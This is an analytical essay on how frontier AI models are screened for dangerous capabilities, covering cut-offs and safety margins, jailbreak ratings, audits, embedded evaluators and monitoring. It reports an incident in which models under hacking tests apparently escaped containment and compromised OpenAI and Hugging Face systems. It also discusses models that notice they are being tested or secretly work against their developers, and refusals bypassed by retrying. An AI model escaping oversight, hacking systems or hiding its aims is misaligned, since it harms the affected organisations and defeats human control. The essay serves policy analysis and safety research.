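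De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also wants written reasons, a right of appeal to another authority, and a rule that a model may be released when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This last rule is fair to developers but could weaken the screen, because a dangerous model could be released if understaffed testers ran out of time.

She proposes annual public statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. These would be an improvement, but they couldn't easily reveal favouritism. Suppose three companies each submit four models in a year and the government restricts five of the twelve, including three from one company. If the government picked the five at random, at least three would come from that company about 15% of the time. An inspector who could read the individual decisions would learn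 far more than the public would from the totals.

Companies keep some of their criteria private too. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic maintained a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It shared the list only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Secrecy is reasonable for a detailed list of what a model needs to know to help build a weapon. But it means other developers can't adopt the same threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has changed it.

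#### The exemption for open and cheaper models

The American scheme reportedly covers only closed models. Semafor, citing Politico, says it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt "lower-cost AI software". The two exemptions overlap, since many open-weight models are cheap, but they aren't the same.

Both exemptions have practical justifications. Cheaper models are usually less capable, and the government has few testers. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to voluntarily submit them to the NSA.

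Price is a poor measure of danger, though, and an exemption for open weights would spare the riskier models from screening. In the example at the start of this section, the model that let through twenty times as many attempts would skip the screen. The exemption is also unfair to closed developers, who might wait 30 days while an equally capable open model is released immediately. It gives companies that are undecided about publishing their weights a small reason to do so.

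### OpenAI's shared thresholds

Altman and Brockman propose two principles in their post. The first would limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, with limits that can change as safety techniques improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want to base these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

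Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

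Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Perplexity has some advantages as a screen. It is inexpensive to measure, developers can track it during training, and it saturates more slowly than a set of exam questions. Developers can also measure it before any safety training, so refusals don't lower the result.

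A perplexity threshold would have missed the most important advance of recent years. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, became much more capable without better perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the industry had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023, all the progress up to GPT-5.2 might have stayed within it. A perplexity threshold would therefore rely heavily on the "other evaluations" OpenAI mentions alongside it.

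The scores also aren't currently comparable between companies. OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code, which other laboratories don't have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being more intelligent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, and that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. An independent body with a secret collection of new text could solve part of the problem by scoring every model on the same characters instead of the same tokens. It would still have to decide how much of the text should be code, mathematics or Swahili.

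To go past the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that its model is "monitorable", meaning that people can reliably detect unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. This requirement targets loss of control more than misuse. It also fits open-weight models badly, because a developer might prove in the laboratory that a model is easy to monitor but have no way to monitor other people's copies once it is published.

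The proposal would thus make the test and cut-off uniform but leave the permitted risk to a judgement about which safeguards are "sufficient". The post accepts that some judgement is inevitable but doesn't say who would make it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI said in an earlier policy proposal that international standards would not automatically create licensing or mandatory pre-release reviews. Without licensing, mandatory reviews or something similar, a company that crossed the limit would face criticism from its rivals and perhaps nothing else.

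### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the US government set hazard levels for AI models. It objects that companies currently decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with an implementation plan.

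This approach is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that works with a more dangerous pathogen needs stronger containment, whether it belongs to a university or a drug company. The same principle would rule out competitor clauses in AI, because a rival's weak safeguards wouldn't change a model's hazard level or its developer's obligations. Publishing the levels would also address much of De Mooy's complaint about secrecy.

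The analogy is weakest on measurement. Officials can weigh the plutonium in a building, and a known pathogen changes little from year to year. Assigning an AI model to a level requires the same tests that companies struggle with now, so the government would have the same problem with false passes. Six months is also a short time to agree on a scale for three very different dangers, when the Forum's members haven't yet settled what "significant" help with a biological weapon means.

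If the safeguards required at a level included account monitoring, no open-weight model could comply, and the scale would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model at that level. Such a ban follows from a limit on residual risk and may well be right for the most dangerous models. But it would be a major decision about competition as well as safety, and it would be better for Congress to make it openly than for agencies to make it through a list of technical requirements.

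The plan also calls for independent examiners inside the companies, like those who supervise large banks and nuclear plants, and for consequences if companies hide known risks. Without examiners, written levels would be only as consistent as the companies' own testing. The same examiner, or at least the same agency, could see how hard each company had tried to draw out its model's abilities.

### The Forum's jailbreak rating

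The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework grades how serious a particular jailbreak is, as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does for flaws in ordinary software. Business Standard's *AI jailbreak* describes the framework's aim as a common method for measuring attempts to get around models' cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't yet cover biology.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* sets out the four scores, each from zero to three:

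| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large sums, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

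The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A jailbreak that anybody can use shouldn't rate highly if it only helps them do what a cheap black-market service already does.

Regulators can't set a uniform limit on residual risk while each company describes its safeguard failures in its own terms. With a shared rating scale, a rule could bar all companies from releasing a model with a known critical jailbreak, and people would have a fair idea of what that meant.

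However, the rating is relative to other models. As they improve, the same jailbreak of the same model can fall from two to zero even though it gives the attacker as much help as before. This is sensible for a team deciding which flaws to fix first. As a condition for release, it would work like a competitor clause, because the bar would drop whenever another developer published a capable model with weak safeguards. It would be odd for such a release to improve competitors' ratings. Reporting the absolute level of help alongside the relative score would show readers which had changed.

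The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July 2026 when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic was working on that version with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of them members of the Forum. These companies are therefore writing the scale that would rate their own safeguards. They probably know more about jailbreaks than anyone else, but they also benefit from a scale that treats a failure as less serious when their rivals have failed too. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system in the meantime.

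## Capability changes after release

A screening evaluation measures what a model can do on the day of the test, but people may use the model for years afterwards and get better at using it. A post-release gain is an increase in what a released model can do, and it can invalidate a pass that was correct at the time of the test.

### How a released model becomes more capable

Users can get more out of a model without changing it. They can write better prompts, or better agent software that splits a job into steps, keeps notes and calls the model repeatedly. They can also connect the model to new tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers who linked a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. Users can also pay for more computing time on each task, so the model works longer or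 makes more attempts.

Fine-tuning changes the model and requires either a copy of the weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service. The developer can also update the model. If the updated model keeps the same name, customers may not know that it differs from the version in the published test results.

Other changes affect exposure, meaning who can use a model's abilities, without changing the abilities themselves. A company might open a model to the public after months of limiting access to a few partners. Somebody might find a new jailbreak or steal the weights. New jailbreaks are likely, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system the institute had tested.

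Changes in exposure shouldn't affect the result of a capability screen unless the testers used a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. In that case, a new jailbreak reveals abilities the test missed, and the model will seem to have improved. Theft can change both exposure and capability, because a thief with the weights can remove the refusals and then fine-tune the model on dangerous material the developer left out of its training data.

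### Why nobody can take back open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a capability gain after release by blocking a tool, limiting the computing time per task, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently gives up such options when it publishes the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards, although sometimes this is hardly necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

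Customers like being able to build a product on an open model without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. But the developer can't change or retire existing copies of a dangerous model either, and people can try any prompt, tool or fine-tuning method invented after its release. An open model therefore needs to stay below the threshold for as long as people keep copies, rather than only until its developer's next test, as with a closed model.

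Open models can also be cheap to run. In AISI's simulated network attacks, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the others. AISI found that the two open models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

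### Gains expressed as training compute

Davidson and colleagues compared improvements on very different tests, such as a mathematics exam and a set of programming tasks, by asking how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the new technique.

Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40%, and a better prompting method raises its score to 50%. If a similar model without the method needs training compute C′ to reach 50%, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the method raised the score on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

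In one case, a fine-tuned model wrote 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. Using this method, a model with 6 billion parameters beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took about 0.05% as much compute as training the original model, but answering each question took roughly 200 times as much as before.

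Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some matched an increase of more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Many more organisations could therefore afford to improve a frontier model than the few that could afford to train one.

The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single figure. Inventors tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. A very high figure may also only mean that extra training barely helps on that test. For example, one combination of techniques had an estimated gain of 1,200,000 in mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of the figures in that group implausibly high. Many gains are also narrow. Teaching a model to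 use a calculator helps with arithmetic and not much else.

These 2023 estimates are now mainly of historical interest. One technique, asking a model to think step by step, produced a gain above 9 on many tests. Today's reasoning models do this without being asked, so their test results already include that gain. Developers can't use the 2023 estimates to work out how much improvement is still to come.

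### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

Recent results show how much the software around a model can affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 its creators tested GPT-6 Astra with two set-ups on the same day, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

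In the first set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second used OpenAI-designed features that kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of losing them.

The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the first set-up and 98.6% with the second, a difference of about 36 points. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a difference of more than 80 points. The "max" runs cost about $26,000 with the first set-up and $17,000 with the second.

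OpenAI had already seen the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software had also dropped the oldest moves once the history got too long. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the company's explanation.

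The games don't measure a dangerous capability. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and a model that gains 36 points on them might be no better at helping someone grow a virus. Astra also didn't improve over time, because both set-ups were available on the day of the test.

The results matter for screening because different testers use different software. OpenAI's own staff would presumably use the set-up that suits its models. A government that tested every company's model with the same plain software, for fairness, might measure much less capability than customers could get from the product. It could clear a model based on that score, and an apparent gain in capability would follow as soon as the model went on sale.

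### Computing time and hacking

AISI's hacking tests are much closer to a real danger. They estimate a model's time horizon, which here is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, without any retraining.

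Newer models gained more from a larger computing budget than older ones did. The gain also varied by subject, and on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. A cyber screen may therefore need to allow for larger gains than a screen based on written biology questions.

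Falling prices can make a screen outdated even if the model's abilities stay the same. If a 50-million-token attack is too expensive for most criminals today, a tester might reasonably leave it out. Once the price drops, many more people can afford the attack, and the tester's assumption no longer holds.

#### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI also tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) completed it in 6 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

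With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split the 9 successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. However, the newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

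The gain probably came before release, though. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the earlier version as an internal checkpoint and says Anthropic released a much stronger one to participants in Project Glasswing, its limited early release. The Decoder also reports that partners received the version that finished 6 of 10. AISI's first published results therefore seem to be for a weaker model than the one people outside Anthropic were using. If a screen had cleared the earlier version, its result would already have been out of date at release.

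The simulations are also easier than many real attacks because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The results are good evidence of danger to small, poorly protected networks, but much weaker evidence of danger to well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

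### Deriving the safety margin

A developer can allow for post-release gains by setting the cut-off below the capability threshold. Suppose experts estimate that a model at the threshold would score T on a screen. A new model scores s when the developer tests it, and its score could later rise by as much as g. To catch every model that could reach the threshold, the developer has to flag any model for which s + g ≥ T. The cut-off is therefore T − g, and g is the safety margin.

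If the threshold is 60% and the largest gain expected after release is 15 points, the cut-off is 45%. A model that scores 50% goes to full assessment, because it could reach 65%. With a cut-off of 60%, the same model would have passed and might have crossed the threshold a few months later. A model that scores 40% passes either way, since it could reach only 55%.

The cut-off should include a separate margin for errors in the test. If weak elicitation might also have lowered the score by 5 points, the cut-off should be 40%.

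The size of the gain depends on how long the developer waits before testing again. If scores can rise by 2.5 points a month, a developer that retests every six months needs the 15-point margin. One that retests once a year needs 30 points, which puts the cut-off at 30%. More frequent testing allows a smaller margin, as long as the developer can act on a bad result. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw them, so its margin has to cover all of the model's later gains.

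Developers can also build in a margin by counting unreliable successes. Davidson and colleagues describe a rule from Anthropic's 2023 policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and reached the evaluation threshold if it passed half of the tasks. This flags a model before better tools make it reliable.

#### Why the gain is hard to forecast

Nobody knows g, but a developer might estimate it using the largest gain any of its earlier models made after release. If it has records for ten models and the next model's gain comes from the same distribution, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the new gain will be larger than all ten. The real chance is probably higher, because larger models often benefit more from new techniques and newer ones get more out of extra computing time.

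Techniques also interact, so a new tool that is useless with today's agent software might be very useful with next year's. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each additional technique usually adds less than the one before, but they found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together.

Even a well-measured gain may not carry over to another model or setting. Astra gained 36 points from better software at one setting and more than 80 at another. If a developer with a 60% threshold set an 80-point margin to allow for such gains, the cut-off would be −20% and the screen would flag every model. The best remedy is to use better software and larger budgets in the test itself, because the margin no longer has to cover gains that testers find before release.

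#### What a large margin costs

A larger margin sends more harmless models to specialists. Suppose the scores of 20 models are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A cut-off of 60% flags about 8 of them. Adding a 30-point margin lowers the cut-off to 30% and flags about 14, so specialists have six more full assessments to do. If the developer can't do them all, it has to delay the remaining models or add safeguards that some of them don't need.

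The right margin depends on how harmful a false pass would be. A developer that can withdraw a model and close accounts might reasonably accept a smaller margin than one about to publish the weights.

### Rules for repeating the tests

METR's template requires a new full evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. It also requires one at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. The compute rule alone could miss these improvements because they don't require a fourfold increase in compute. By the 2023 estimates, a single new technique often improved performance more than a fourfold increase in compute would, at least on the tests where it helped.

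However, both rules belong to the template's Frontier Measures, which apply only after a model has failed the screening evaluation. For models that pass, METR's template has the developer promise evaluation after deployment in general terms and discuss its scores with an outside auditor every three to six months. It doesn't set an interval for screening a released model again. The least-studied models therefore get the weakest protection against later capability gains. This is defensible for models far below the cut-off, but less so for those just below it.

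Anthropic's old two-stage policy used the same fourfold and six-month figures. The Risk Reports that replaced it come out every three to six months. Each report must include test results, but the current policy doesn't say the tests must be new. Anthropic could rely on a year-old result if it thought nothing important had changed.

OpenAI's rules depend mainly on the company's own actions. Its Preparedness Framework applies again if OpenAI significantly changes how it offers an existing model and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Such changes include enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding major features, so the rule covers some changes in exposure as well as capability. Under the framework, testers should also fine-tune a model if its weights will be public, which is the right standard because nobody can reverse such a release.

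OpenAI's rules set no fixed interval for testing. The company promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment. These rules may change soon, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

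Google DeepMind's lighter checks also follow the developer's own changes, since it checks later versions of a model after additional training. The EU's Code of Practice lets each company choose what triggers its lighter tests. A company could choose, for example, the appearance of much better agent software, which would catch outside improvements, or its own use of more training compute, which wouldn't. The Code also requires a safety margin for later gains, which could cover outsiders' improvements if the company forecasts them well enough.

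#### Improvements made by outsiders

None of the three companies' rules automatically requires a new test when an outsider makes a model more capable. Retesting at fixed intervals can catch some of these changes. If somebody publishes better agent software in March and the developer retests in June using the best available tools, the new score will reflect the improvement. The score won't reflect a method that a criminal group has kept to itself, and a developer that retests every six months might not learn about a public method until half a year after it appeared.

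The developer of a closed model may notice private improvements sooner by monitoring how people use it. Developers usually can't do this with open weights, but governments can test the published model, as AISI did with GLM-5.2, and repeat the tests whenever better tools appear. After a bad result, hospitals and banks would have some time to strengthen their defences, but the model would remain in use.

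## Other evidence that could set the bar

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so a pre-release screen would have come too late to prevent it. Since then, developers and the US government have given more weight to other kinds of evidence: safety cases, independent audits, evaluators placed inside companies, staged release, and monitoring with incident reporting.

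### The Hugging Face incident

During OpenAI's internal tests of how well several models could hack, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a highly capable internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

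OpenAI kept that model for internal use, so a stricter cut-off for public releases would not have affected it. The reduced safeguards also point to a problem with testing, because a test becomes more dangerous to run as testers get better at eliciting a model's hacking abilities. Developers therefore need containment strong enough for a dangerous model before they know whether the model is dangerous.

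A screen earlier in development might have helped, because a high hacking score could have prompted stronger containment. The behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But OpenAI already had better evidence than a score of what its models could do, because it had signs of what they were already doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

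### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them in decisions about both developing and deploying AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

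A safety case makes a screen's unstated assumptions explicit. Suppose a model fails a hard biology task in all 60 attempts, and its developer wants to conclude that it can't help a novice make a weapon. The developer would have to argue that a weapon-maker needs this skill, that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, that the failures weren't refusals, and that later gains won't exceed the safety margin. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66% (0.9^4), and the score alone doesn't show that uncertainty.

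A safety case can also rest on something other than a model's lack of ability, such as containment. For the model that caused most of the trouble in July, OpenAI would have needed to argue that its containment would hold even if a skilled hacker tried to get out, which no capability score could have shown.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

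According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers penalise models that try to cheat, have strong models attack the test environments to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. Many of the recommended precautions address weaknesses that the July break-in exposed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, though, and leave out internal and external deployment. The break-in happened during evaluations, so a rule applied strictly to training might not have covered it, although the same containment would presumably protect both training and evaluations.

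The requirement for documentation applies to every frontier training run, so a developer can't avoid it with a low score. But screens are still part of the evidence. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs and tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Those smaller tests worked much like a screen, but came before training instead of before release.

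A safety case may rest on the same weak tests as before. If a developer's only evidence is its own benchmarks, a long argument built on them adds no new facts and may make them look stronger than they are. Writing assumptions down does make them much easier to criticize, but this helps only if the critic is independent and can see the underlying evidence. A developer's own staff can write a safety case today, but an independent reviewer has to come from outside.

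### Audits and the White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings.

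On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls, according to Reuters. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" for its board committee to have met.

The auditors should therefore arrive a month before the minimum standards have to exist, and the Accord gives them little guidance until then. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test and names no auditors. It also has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. The signatories are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged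 coordination to slow AI development.

An audit under the Accord, like one under state law, might check only procedure and so approve a weak screen.

But procedure was a large part of what failed at OpenAI. An auditor who had asked in June what staff did when a model escaped its test environment might have discovered that they weren't acting on the warnings, even without knowing how to design a hacking test. Audits therefore seem likely to help most with accidents inside a company. They will do much less to help determine whether a model can coach someone through making a pathogen, unless the auditor has the expertise to repeat the tests.

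It isn't clear who will do this work. California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois will require safety audits, but most existing specialists are small nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, thinks part of the problem is that nobody has settled who will pay for independent evaluators or how they could sustain themselves.

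### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and follows a model through its development, instead of receiving it shortly before launch. In September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies spoke of giving the evaluators access comparable to that of an employee.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how the company responds to an alarm. Someone who tests only the finished model learns almost nothing about either. Apollo is not neutral, since it sells this sort of expertise, but the timing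 of the July incident strongly supports its argument.

#### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders got a first, limited version of this access after the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, investigated at OpenAI's request. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

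They still produced a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out most of the preceding two months, when the behaviour emerged and OpenAI missed its chances to stop it. Those earlier weeks matter more for judging whether OpenAI could be trusted to notice next time.

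#### The November pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones describe what each will do and some of the limits:

| Assessor | Main task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI can withhold some information and choose which staff Apollo interviews |
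| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test its monitors | The alignment assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI must approve the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

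NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't amount to employee-level access, but is glad it is happening at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

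The terms for publication are better than the terms for access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. These rights let readers tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look, which they can't tell from most published screening results.

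Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

#### Anthropic's first evaluator

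Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but an auditor with so much business at stake will find it harder to convince outsiders of a reassuring result. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

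In early October, OpenAI and Anthropic were also bargaining for strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. A company that can block a report can make sure only good news reaches the public, even if it never uses that power.

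#### How far the evaluators can stretch

Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or two person-years (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Doing the same once a year at all six companies that signed the Accord would take twelve person-years annually, and would test only whether models secretly work against their developers. Companies of this size can easily afford that. Finding enough experienced people will be harder, because the third-party field is still relatively new, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Apollo Research argues that outside specialists could spread their effort across several developers, but only if such assessments become normal practice.

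The scarcity makes evaluators dependent on screens. The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near or above a capability threshold, and someone has to identify those models using few resources. OpenAI's pilot partly avoids this dependence by selecting the company's largest training run. The pilot concentrates on alignment and safeguards, so it leaves OpenAI's screens for biological and hacking abilities largely unchanged.

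### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few users and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI now describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

Before a model reaches the public, early users can find problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, then restored limited access.

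Staging would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened in the research stage. Limiting who can use a model does little to control how the model acts on its own.

Staged release is also a weak test for misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack. A trial with 500 randomly chosen users would include such a person only about 5% of the time, and a trial with carefully chosen partners almost never would. A first month without incidents is therefore poor evidence about terrorists, even though it is good evidence about ordinary use. For hacking, staged release is more useful as a head start for defenders than as a test.

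Any developer that keeps a model on its own servers can release it in stages, though this delays sales. A developer that plans to publish the weights can start with a private trial, but can't return to that stage after publishing them. The decision to restrict access doesn't always depend on a test. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities after classifying the model as Critical, but it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without citing any cut-off.

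### Monitoring and incident reporting

Monitoring provides evidence for as long as a model is in use. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Before July, unresolved warnings evidently didn't stop the work. eWeek reported that under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff must halt a flagged process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

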